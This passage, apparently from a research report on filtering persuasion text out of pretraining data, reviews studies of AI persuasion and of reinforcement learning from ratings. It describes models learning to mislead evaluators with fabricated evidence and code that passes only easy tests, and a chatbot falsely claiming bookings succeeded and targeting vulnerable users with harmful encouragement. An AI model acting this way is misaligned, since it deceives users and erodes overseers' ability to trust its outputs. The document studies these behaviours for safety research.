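In some experiments, researchers tell a model to persuade someone, then measure how far that person's opinion moves. These experiments suggest that large models persuade mainly by making many relevant claims, quickly and fluently. A filter on persuasion text would leave most of that ability intact. But every model in these experiments learned from unfiltered text, and the experiments tested whether models could change political opinions, which is different from getting a wrong answer approved.

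### How much size adds

An early experiment, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), used 24 models to write 720 messages on ten US political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Their small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic. Once a model does both reliably, making it larger can't improve either much.

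People read those messages without being able to reply. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations instead, in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

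Comparing commercial models can't isolate the effect of size, because each company post-trains its models differently and keeps the details secret. The researchers therefore fine-tuned open models from the Qwen1.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, for conversation on the same 100,000 examples. Any remaining differences should come from pretraining. Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute added 1.83 points of persuasion (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). The largest model used about 5,000 times as much compute as the smallest, so the estimate implies a difference of nearly 7 points between them. The comparison is imperfect because the two families come from different companies and were presumably trained on different text.

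For models that their developers had post-trained, the estimated gain was 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That is compatible with no effect or with one as large as in the uniformly tuned models, although a direct test did find a difference between the two slopes. Post-training could easily matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably equally large, differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in compute. The more persuasive version also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are thought to be considerably larger.

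### Persuading with many claims

In the same experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each model one of eight instructions at random. The instruction to provide facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from research on human persuasion, moral reframing (tying a position to the listener's values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before arguing), did worse than that basic instruction. Personal information about the listener, such as their initial attitude and reasons for it, added only 0.43 points on average.

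The researchers also measured information density, the number of checkable claims a model made per conversation. Across instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between all conditions, and 75% among developer-trained models. This doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, because an instruction to use facts could also change an answer in other ways.

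Models were less accurate when they packed in more information. About 81% of all claims were accurate, but telling the more persuasive version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its accuracy from 78% to 62%. In one experiment, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56%. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a 405-billion-parameter Llama model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

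A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 text conversations. In the three experiments on political opinions, AI moved listeners 8.2 points further than ordinary crowd workers did and 5.6 points further than the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. It still beat the 43 debaters who returned by 4.1 points after they had about eight hours of coaching, in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

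The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limited AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. This suggests that listeners responded to claims whether or not they were true.

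But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Judging from the reported increase after coaching, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made 12. Evidently each of their claims was more persuasive, or they also persuaded people in some other way. Slowing the AI also changed the length and pace of the conversation, as well as the number of claims. When the researchers included the number of claims and the number of words in the same analysis, claims were the better predictor, which supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

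### Experiments with models as listeners

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) tested persuasion on a language model instead of human listeners. One model argued for a claim over three rounds, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rated its support for the claim from 1 to 7. DeepSeek-R1 raised that rating by 1.27 on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 1.04 and GPT-4o by 0.62, while models with 7 or 8 billion parameters raised it by 0.23 to 0.42. Cheng and You conclude that persuasiveness improves with size, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised the rating by only 0.44, compared with 0.42 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Differences in post-training could explain much of the lead of DeepSeek-R1 and the commercial models.

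The study's 45 human participants only checked whether the listening model's changes in position were reasonable, and nobody tried to persuade them. Its most useful finding for filtering is that small and large models relied most on the same three strategies (evidence, credibility and impact), according to another model that classified the arguments. Larger models also repeated themselves less as a conversation went on, which could mean that they adapted better to the listener or just that they could generate more arguments.

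*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025), a master's thesis, compared four Qwen1.5 models with 1.8 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each wrote arguments in the voice of an invented person, and another model playing a different person reported its beliefs before and after reading them. Larger persuaders did only slightly better, and sometimes slightly worse. The size of the listener mattered more. As a listener, the 7-billion-parameter model changed its beliefs the most, while the 14-billion-parameter model hardly changed them.

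Roy's measure counted any change of belief, so an argument that backfired would have counted as a success. Every argument also had to be at least 500 tokens long, which would have hidden much of the advantage of a model that normally writes more. In their 2025 experiments, which included models from the same Qwen family, Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models were more persuasive to people. That evidence deserves more weight for predicting how people respond.

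### Adding persuasion text instead of removing it

Two studies have added persuasion text during fine-tuning and tested the results on people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. They had more success using a second model to pick, from at least 12 possible replies, the one it predicted would persuade the listener most. This added 2.32 points and made the small Llama model about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, so the small model could already write more persuasive replies than it usually did.

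Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already altered to refuse fewer requests, and fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites so that it would write persuasive text on demand. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one was more persuasive than the other. 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues, either from one of these versions of the model, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source.

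Training on persuasive arguments increased the average change in attitude from 0.103 to 0.178 on the researchers' scale, a fairly small effect (0.30 standard deviations). Training on the pairs did not add significantly to this. The first result is the closest thing to evidence that persuasion text makes a model more persuasive, and so that removing it might help. But the comparison was with a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to write a proper argument about the assigned topic.

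There are other reasons to be cautious about this study. GPT-4's messages were no more persuasive than the neutral text, even though it was told to persuade and had information about each reader. That is hard to reconcile with the large effects in the conversation experiments, although people in this study only read text. The researchers did not preregister the study. They also tested only one size of model, so the results can't show how the effect changes with scale.

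The effect of adding text is also a poor guide to the effect of removing it. All these models had already been trained on a huge amount of persuasion during pretraining. If models learn most of what they can about persuasion from the first few million words, another 9,000 conversations would change little, but removing nearly all the persuasion text could still have a large effect.

### What a filter would take away

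The table divides persuasive ability into ingredients. The last column is a judgment, not a measurement.

| Ingredient | Evidence that it makes models more persuasive | Likely effect of a persuasion filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts to cite | Strong, from human listeners | Almost none |
| Coherence and staying on topic | Moderate, from human readers | Almost none |
| Speed and length of replies | Strong, from human listeners | None |
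| Adapting to the listener | A small gain with human listeners | Slight |
| Following an instruction to persuade | Limited, from the wording of models' messages | Slight |
| Building a one-sided case | Mixed, from fine-tuning | Partial removal |
| Named persuasion techniques | None for the two that did worse than a simple instruction | Removal of much of the text about them |
| Flattery and false assurance | Not tested separately in these experiments | Partial removal |
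| Tendency to persuade without instructions | Not tested in these experiments | Unknown |

Facts come from encyclopedias, news and research papers, which any useful model needs. Fluency comes from almost all text, and speed depends on hardware and software. A filter would therefore not affect the three ingredients with the best evidence behind them. Models learn to follow instructions mostly in later training. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes a comparison in which a 7-billion-parameter model was worse than larger ones at making its language more or less persuasive on request.

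Of the skills that make a large model persuasive, building a one-sided case is the one for which a filter's effect is hardest to predict. A model that knows many facts about immigration still has to pick the ones that support its position and leave out the rest. It could learn to do this from editorials, debates and advertising, which a wide filter would remove and a narrow one would mostly keep. But it could also learn from court judgments, research papers and textbooks, which also give reasons for their conclusions, so it is unclear how much of this skill depends on persuasion text.

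A filter for obviously persuasive style would probably miss a lot of what persuades people. In the 2026 experiments, AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders but was still more persuasive.

Removing what a model knows about moral reframing could make it less persuasive, even if telling it to use moral reframing doesn't help. A model told only to be persuasive may already use such techniques when they suit the conversation, and telling it to use a particular one may make it do so where it doesn't fit. The experiments show that models can do very well without concentrating on these techniques, but not that they would do equally well if they had never read about them.

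These ingredients also affect how the benefit of filtering would change with scale. If a filter removed some techniques but none of the facts or fluency, and this lowered a model's persuasive effect by one point at every size, the benefit would be flat, as described earlier. That point would be a sixth of the effect for a model that moves opinions by 6 points. If the effect grew by 1.83 points with each tenfold increase in compute, it would be about a tenth for a model with a hundred times the compute. The benefit could still grow if larger models became more persuasive by making better use of persuasion text, but none of these experiments can test that.

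### From changing opinions to winning approval

Misleading raters is probably harder for a model than changing people's opinions. Participants in the opinion experiments judged contested policies, whereas raters judge answers that are often right or wrong. Someone rating an answer about a story can check it against the story. Raters also usually see a finished answer, which is more like a written message than a conversation, and written messages persuaded people less.

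A persuasion method that works for one purpose may fail for another. Hackenburg and colleagues had earlier found that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action, so in their experiment on charitable giving they told Claude Opus 4.6 to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers increased it by about 7 pence. Facts helped here too, but the model needed different instructions, and approving a wrong answer is a different kind of decision from donating or taking political action.

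The finding that people struggle to spot false claims probably does carry over to larger models. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up. A rater who can check sources should do better, but only with enough time. Suppose a wrong answer depends on one false claim, and the rater can check three claims chosen at random. If the answer contains 12 claims, the rater has a 25% chance of finding the false one, and if it contains 37, the chance is 8%. A larger model that can put more facts in an answer could therefore get more wrong answers approved without having learned anything about persuasion.

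But adding more claims helps hide one important mistake in a mostly accurate answer much more than it helps an answer full of errors. If a quarter of the claims were false, three random checks would catch at least one false claim about 60% of the time with either number of claims. Among the uniformly tuned models in the 2025 experiments, larger ones were more accurate, so their mistakes may be harder to find.

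Models that know more also give fewer wrong answers. As models grow, raters could therefore approve fewer wrong answers overall, even if they approve a higher share of the ones they see. The opinion experiments can't measure this effect, because the model was assigned a position and facts only helped it argue for that position.

Persuasion also doesn't have to last as long with raters as it does in an election campaign, because a rater only has to believe an answer long enough to approve it. In the 2026 opinion experiments, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, a drop that matters a great deal for a campaign.

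The biggest gap is that the researchers didn't separately test the tricks that seem most useful against raters, such as flattery or a false claim to have checked every detail. We therefore can't tell from their results whether such tricks work better on a hurried rater than a large number of facts does. If they do, filtering them out could help more than the opinion experiments suggest, provided the model didn't still learn them from ordinary conversation.

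## Whether training on human ratings restores what filtering removed

A persuasion filter changes only what a model learns in pretraining. Raters begin to reward exploitation after that, so training on their ratings could teach a filtered model the strategies it missed. In theory, this training can make a model use an uncommon strategy almost all the time, but it works poorly for a strategy the model hardly ever tries. There is no persuasion-filtered model to test, so the evidence comes from unfiltered models that learned to mislead people and from models without medical knowledge that researchers later fine-tuned on medical text.

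### How reinforcement learning multiplies a rare strategy

Developers usually don't let reinforcement learning pursue reward without limit. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the new model's answers become less typical of the old one's. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximize

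average reward − β × KL divergence.

Suppose that every answer either uses a certain exploitative strategy or doesn't, and that using it raises the reward by A, its advantage. If the starting model uses it with probability q and the trained model with probability p, the quantity to maximize is, apart from a constant,

pA − β[p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

This is highest where its derivative with respect to p is zero, which gives

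p/(1 − p) = exp(A/β) × q/(1 − q).

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds that the model uses the strategy, meaning the chance that it does divided by the chance that it doesn't. Training multiplies these odds by exp(A/β), however small they were at the start.

With an advantage of 1 and a β of 0.1, the multiplier is e^10, or about 22,000. A strategy that begins in 1 answer in 100 ends up in about 99.5% of answers. One that begins in 1 in 10,000 ends up in 69%, and one that begins in 1 in 1,000,000 ends up in 2%. The effect of a filter therefore depends on how common the strategy was before filtering. Reducing it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would lower its final frequency by four percentage points, while reducing it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 would lower it by 67 points.

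The developer's choice of β matters as much as the filter. If β were 0.05, the multiplier would be about 485 million, and even the one-in-a-million strategy would appear in 99.8% of answers. If β were 0.2, the multiplier would be only 148, and the 1-in-10,000 strategy would appear in less than 2% of answers.

A larger advantage can also cancel out a filter. Making a strategy 100 times rarer has the same effect on the final odds as reducing its advantage by β × ln 100, which is 0.46 in this example. If a larger model's greater skill raised the strategy's advantage from 1 to 1.46, that model would use the strategy as often after filtering as the smaller model did without filtering.

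Larger models might also use the strategy more often from the start. In every case in the invented example below, the advantage is 1, β is 0.1, and the filter makes the strategy 100 times rarer.

| Model | Start, unfiltered | Start, filtered | End, unfiltered | End, filtered | Benefit in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 2% | 0.02% | 2 |
| Medium | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 69% | 2% | 67 |
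| Large | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 69% | 31 |
| Very large | 1 in 2 | 1 in 200 | nearly 100% | 99% | 1 |

As models get larger, the benefit rises and then falls, although the filter works equally well at every size. The benefit is the drop in how often the model uses the strategy, which differs somewhat from the drop in how often raters accept a wrong answer. A small experiment could still miss the effect in the first row and lead a developer to give up on a filter that would have helped at the medium size. An experiment at the medium size would lead a developer to adopt a filter that would help less at a larger size.

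### Finding the strategy in the first place

The formula describes where training would end if it could continue indefinitely. In practice, raters and reward models can only reward answers that the model writes. In 100,000 sampled answers, a strategy used in 1 of every 100 answers would appear about 1,000 times, and one used in 1 of every 10,000 would appear about ten times. A one-in-a-million strategy would have about a 10% chance of appearing at least once. A filter that makes a strategy this rare could protect raters better than the formula implies.

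But training can also reach a rare strategy in steps. Suppose the strategy combines a false claim to have checked the answer, an invented quotation and a confident tone, and that each occurs independently in 1 answer in 100. All three would then occur together in one answer in a million. If each raises ratings by itself, training will make each more common, and so the combination will become more common too. Training may never reach the combination if the three raise ratings only when they occur together.

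This is another reason to expect filtering to work better against strategies that need several parts than against simple tricks like falsely claiming "I checked this".

### Models that learned to mislead raters

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment in which ordinary training on human ratings made models more misleading. They used two models with 7 billion parameters, one for questions about long stories and one for programming. For the story questions, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on general chatbot preferences. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

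The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They judged answers to 250 questions for each task and earned more when they were right.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
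| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. On the stories, the trained model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In programming, it wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed 27% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's attempt passed 58% but failed the first test an evaluator tried.

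The programming result is especially relevant to filtering because a model can write code that handles easy cases and fails on hard ones without having read about persuasion. It needs to know how to program and to be rewarded for passing easy tests, and a persuasion filter would change neither.

Later work has cast doubt on the story results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found that it cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500 during training. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened examples as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with general preferences, the model learned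 to choose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then switched to a newer model that could take in the whole story, gave the reward model the story as well, and had the model reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw reward increase at the expense of accuracy. When they went back to shortened stories but kept the other changes, the model learned little but its accuracy didn't fall, so shortening the stories can't by itself explain the original result.

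Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they retested only one of the two reward models for stories. About a third of the programming problems were too long for the space allowed, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues reply in the LessWrong version of the critique that many companies have to shorten texts this way. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who lack time to check it, and they still consider their experiment an example of unintended deception.

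The critique is convincing about the size of the effect on story questions, but the reason for concern remains. In the formula, the advantage of misleading a rater depends on the model's alternatives. A model that can find the right answer gains less by defending a wrong one, as the improvement to 72% suggests. When neither the model nor the reward model can identify the right answer, training can reward only how convincing the argument is. Larger models should face this situation less often on any given set of questions, but developers also ask them harder ones.

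### Learning from users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied training a chatbot on the approval of its users instead of paid raters. Other language models played the users. In each round, the chatbot, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, held a new set of conversations. Training then made it more likely to write replies like those in the top-scoring sixteenth and less likely to write ones like those in the bottom sixteenth.

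In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip for a user and received an error message that the user couldn't see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather. In another, users talked about problems such as drinking or gambling, and the chatbot learned to encourage the behavior if that was what they wanted to hear. When only 2% of these users were open to such encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize that 2% from their descriptions and gave the rest sensible advice.

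The chatbot had already gone through safety training and behaved well at the start in nearly every setting. Its only way of finding new strategies was random variation in its replies. Harmful behavior still appeared within a few rounds. The configuration used for most runs implies fewer than 4,000 conversations per round, even in the setting with the most variants, so a one-in-a-million strategy would almost certainly not have come up that soon. Either the harmful replies were more common than they seemed, or training reached them through small changes that each earned a little more approval. Williams and colleagues suspect that their method is good at picking up such changes.

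They also tried to block this by filtering the later training data. Before each round, GPT-4o-mini discarded conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to steer users away from booking. In two other settings, it still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that GPT-4o-mini had let through. Mixing in ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

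A persuasion filter could fail in a similar way. Even if it removed most examples of false assurance from pretraining, raters would still reward a misleading choice of facts. Training on their ratings would probably teach the model whichever exploitative strategy remained easiest to find, and raters might notice that strategy less than false assurance.

These users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected manipulation to be rewarded. Paid raters are also harder to target, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn tricks that work on raters in general, but it can't use them only on the most gullible 2%. Chandna and colleagues, who include one of the lead researchers on the user-feedback study, accept that optimizing for user feedback has already led commercial systems to mislead people. They question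 only how much ordinary training on paid raters' judgments does the same.

Williams and colleagues found the same kind of harmful behavior in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. They ran this test to check that the effect wasn't limited to one model, and they tuned the training less carefully for Gemma, so the results are weak evidence about whether larger models learn to exploit users faster.

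In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models to play a game in which players discuss who among them is secretly working against the group. The models had no human games to imitate at this stage, which suggests that models don't need demonstrations of a particular kind of argument to get better at it. But these models had already learned from ordinary text how people accuse and defend each other, which is some of what a persuasion filter would try to remove.

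None of these three experiments used a filtered model. They show that training for human approval can bring out misleading behavior in models whose training data included plenty of text about it. A filtered model might take longer to start misleading people or find fewer ways to do it, but we can't estimate the size of either effect from these results.

### How quickly filtered models relearn medicine

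Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how quickly filtered models recover when deliberately taught the missing subject. They trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages, with medicine as the subject to filter out. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers until the models predicted other medical papers as well as an unfiltered model with no extra training.

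The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers this took. The last column is for a method that filters documents and also, every 50 steps during pretraining, changes the model to make it worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
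| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

The largest document-filtered model needed only about one book's worth of medical text, slightly less than the smallest model needed. Token filtering worked a little better as models grew, but Glarou and Jaggi removed 20% of tokens from the largest model's training data and 15% from the others'. The stricter filter could explain some or all of the increase from 0.18 to 0.23. They also pretrained only one model for each combination of size and method.

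The larger models had trained on more text, so the amount they needed for relearning was a much smaller share of their pretraining data. For the document-filtered models, it equaled about 0.006% of pretraining tokens at the smallest size and 0.0005% at the largest. Rathi and Radford found the same trend in their fine-tuning tests, where larger models needed proportionally less medical text to catch up with the unfiltered baseline.

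These results complicate the finding that filtering works better on larger models. The larger filtered models were further behind when measured by compute slowdown, but they didn't need more medical text to catch up. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, document filtering had raised the models' average loss on medical questions by about 1.2 to 1.4 at every size before fine-tuning. As explained earlier, the same gap in loss counts as a larger slowdown in a larger model, but a small amount of well-chosen text may close it just as easily as in a smaller one.

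The type of filter made a bigger difference in Rathi and Radford's experiment than in Glarou and Jaggi's. Rathi and Radford compared each filter with an unlearning method, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned model to catch up, and the token-removal model needed 13 times as many. Token removal was therefore nearly nine times as hard to undo as document filtering, compared with about twice as hard in Glarou and Jaggi's largest models. The two teams used different classifiers and removed different amounts of text, which may explain much of the difference.

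EleutherAI's filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model still knew less about hazardous biology than the unfiltered model after about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. This seems to contradict the results above, but EleutherAI tested factual knowledge with questions, while the medical studies measured how well models predicted the next word of a paper. A model can quickly get better at prediction by learning how medical papers are organized and phrased, without learning many of the facts.

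Learning to persuade raters seems closer to the quick kind, since it probably takes few new facts. Larger models could therefore relearn persuasion from very little text, much as the document-filtered models got better at predicting medical papers.

Models learn more slowly from ratings than from text, however. A medical paper gives the model a correct next word at every position, while a rating is a single score for a whole answer, with no indication of which sentence earned it. The medical researchers also chose the training settings that restored performance fastest, whereas a developer training on ratings isn't trying to restore persuasion. The medical figures therefore probably overstate how quickly a model would relearn persuasion from ratings.

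Suppression made relearning up to 20 times slower than document filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size, but the largest model still caught up after about 2 million tokens, or 0.01% of its pretraining text. Glarou and Jaggi tested only medicine, and the method would be riskier for persuasion. It makes the removed text less likely, so a model trained to avoid the sentences that people use to reassure each other might also become worse at honest reassurance.

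### Persuasion in the fine-tuning data

Supervised fine-tuning, which comes before training on ratings, can also bring back persuasion. *Emergent Persuasion* found that even honest arguments on harmless topics can do this. The researchers took a published collection of 1,294 arguments, removed the 280 that were deliberately deceptive, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the rest. They then had it talk to simulated users who doubted a claim, without telling it to persuade them, and used another model to judge whether it tried to.

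The share of conversations in which the model argued for a conspiracy theory rose from 23% to 59%. The share rose from 25% to 33% for claims in favor of weakening human control over AI, and from 59% to 72% for harmless opinions. It hardly changed on controversial subjects (78% before and 77% after), but the test counted only arguments for a claim, so it would have missed cases where the model had begun to argue against one.

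Fine-tuning on about a thousand examples changed how often the model took sides, even on topics that weren't in the examples. This suggests that a developer could remove persuasion from trillions of tokens and then restore the tendency with a small set of well-written arguments. But the Qwen model was unfiltered, so fine-tuning may have brought out habits it had already learned in pretraining, and a filtered model might have responded less. The researchers also tested only one model and measured how often it tried to persuade, not whether it succeeded.

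Fine-tuning data can undo the effect of filtering even if it contains no manipulation, because it determines how often the model uses each strategy when reinforcement learning starts. Wen and colleagues, for example, first trained their story model to imitate answers and arguments from an earlier study of debate. Suppose filtering has reduced a strategy to 1 answer in 1,000,000, and fine-tuning raises it to 1 in 100. With the advantage and penalty used earlier, the strategy would end up in about 99.5% of answers instead of 2%, eliminating nearly all the benefit of filtering.

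A developer could also filter the fine-tuning data, which is small enough for a large model, or even people, to check far more carefully than a pretraining corpus. Deciding what to remove would be harder, because people want a chatbot to recommend things, give reasons and sometimes disagree with them. But if raters kept approving convincing wrong answers, training would still reward any misleading strategy the model found by itself.

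## What small-model ablations can and cannot predict

Training a frontier model several times to compare filters would cost too much, so a developer would have to judge a persuasion filter mainly by its effect on smaller models. Trying the filter first on the full-sized model is risky because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a developer may find out only at the end of a long training run that a filter hasn't worked, and might then have to retrain the model from scratch.

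Small experiments predict fairly well which of two training corpora will produce the better general-purpose model. It is harder to predict from them how much a persuasion filter will reduce rater exploitation in a model trained with about a million times more compute.

### How far the experiments are from the largest models

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs. A common rule of thumb is

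C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, that means 36 billion tokens and about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 1.3 million times as much. EleutherAI's filtered model, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, comes to about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which narrows the gap to about 22,000.

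The figure for the largest models is uncertain, because many developers don't publish training details. Epoch AI calls its estimate for Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) speculative. When it infers compute from a model's test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The figure may also be out of date, because Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest run a year later would have used over six million times as much compute as Rathi and Radford's largest model.

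An error of that size matters little compared with how far we would have to extrapolate. Rathi and Radford's models span a factor of about 900 in compute, or almost three orders of magnitude. Applying their trend to the largest models would mean extending it by another six orders of magnitude.

### What a small model may fail to show

A small model may exploit its raters so rarely that a filter has almost nothing to reduce. Suppose a filter reduces this exploitation by a fifth at every model size. If raters accept 40% of a large model's wrong answers, the filter lowers this to 32%. Researchers would need about 560 wrong answers each from the filtered and unfiltered models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If raters accept only 2% of a small model's wrong answers, because most are garbled, the filter lowers this to 1.6%, and researchers would need about 17,000 from each. With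 fewer, they might wrongly conclude that the filter doesn't work.

Small models' results can be more predictive when researchers use a finer measure than test scores. In *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the programming tests were also too hard for the small models, and scores on them were almost useless for predicting which corpus would make a larger model better at programming. Predictions based on how much probability a small model gave to the correct answer were right about 80% of the time. The same change didn't help with two mathematics tests. For persuasion, researchers could measure how much probability a small model gives to misleading sentences that larger models have used successfully. But this wouldn't show whether the model would write such sentences, because it can give a sentence a relatively high probability and still never generate it.

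The classifier can also be far more capable than the small model it filters for. Gemma 2 9B, which helped Rathi and Radford label medical tokens, is five times the size of their largest filtered model. A developer filtering data for its most capable model so far has no stronger model to label it. The new model might learn manipulation from text that no existing classifier flags as manipulative. Small models probably can't learn from such text, so experiments on them wouldn't reveal the problem.

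Improving the classifier might help less than expected. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes BETR, Apple's method for selecting web pages that resemble the questions in standard tests. In one comparison, a language model with 302 million parameters identified such pages more accurately than a simple text classifier (82% against 75%). Yet models trained on the pages the language model selected scored slightly lower on the tests (61.6 against 62.2).

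Another problem is that most of the evidence on filtering and model size comes from measurements of loss, while a persuasion filter is supposed to change how people respond to a model. The BETR experiments suggest that the same change in data can affect some abilities much more than others. On elementary science questions, models trained on selected pages needed only about a tenth of the compute to match models trained on unselected ones. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, they needed more than half. The researchers suggest that selecting data works best when the relevant information is concentrated in particular documents, as facts often are. If the same is true of removing data, a persuasion filter should have less effect than a medical one, because models learn much of persuasion from ordinary text.

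### How training settings can reverse a result

Even at one model size, which of two corpora gives better results can depend on how researchers train the models. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), Wang, Wu and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter models on two versions of a web corpus, one with duplicates removed more strictly. The stricter version gave worse results at one learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, but better results at a slightly higher one.

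Wang and colleagues explain how this can happen by looking at a single training step. If the learning rate is η, the step changes the loss on test text by roughly

−ηa + η²c/2.

Here a measures how closely the direction of the step matches the one that would most improve the model on the test text, and c measures how sharply the loss curves along the step. In an invented example, a is 1 and c is 8 for the first corpus, while a is 0.8 and c is 2 for the second. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first corpus lowers the loss by 0.0096 and the second by 0.0079. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first lowers it by 0.06 and the second by 0.07, so the second corpus now looks better.

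Wang and colleagues argue that the common practice of using identical training settings for every corpus does not make a comparison fair, because a developer would tune the settings to suit whichever corpus it chose. Their proposed fix, which takes little compute, is to train the small models with a tiny learning rate. Across 23 corpora, this made the ranking from a 125-million-parameter model agree almost perfectly with the ranking from carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter models (rank correlation above 0.95).

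Training with very small steps is unlikely to fix the problem for persuasion. Wang and colleagues ranked corpora by loss on general text, which they could measure even in a barely trained model. But a model trained this way would probably never learn to write a convincing wrong answer. To test a persuasion filter, researchers would have to tune the filtered and unfiltered models separately, which takes much more compute.

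### Filters that worked best on small models

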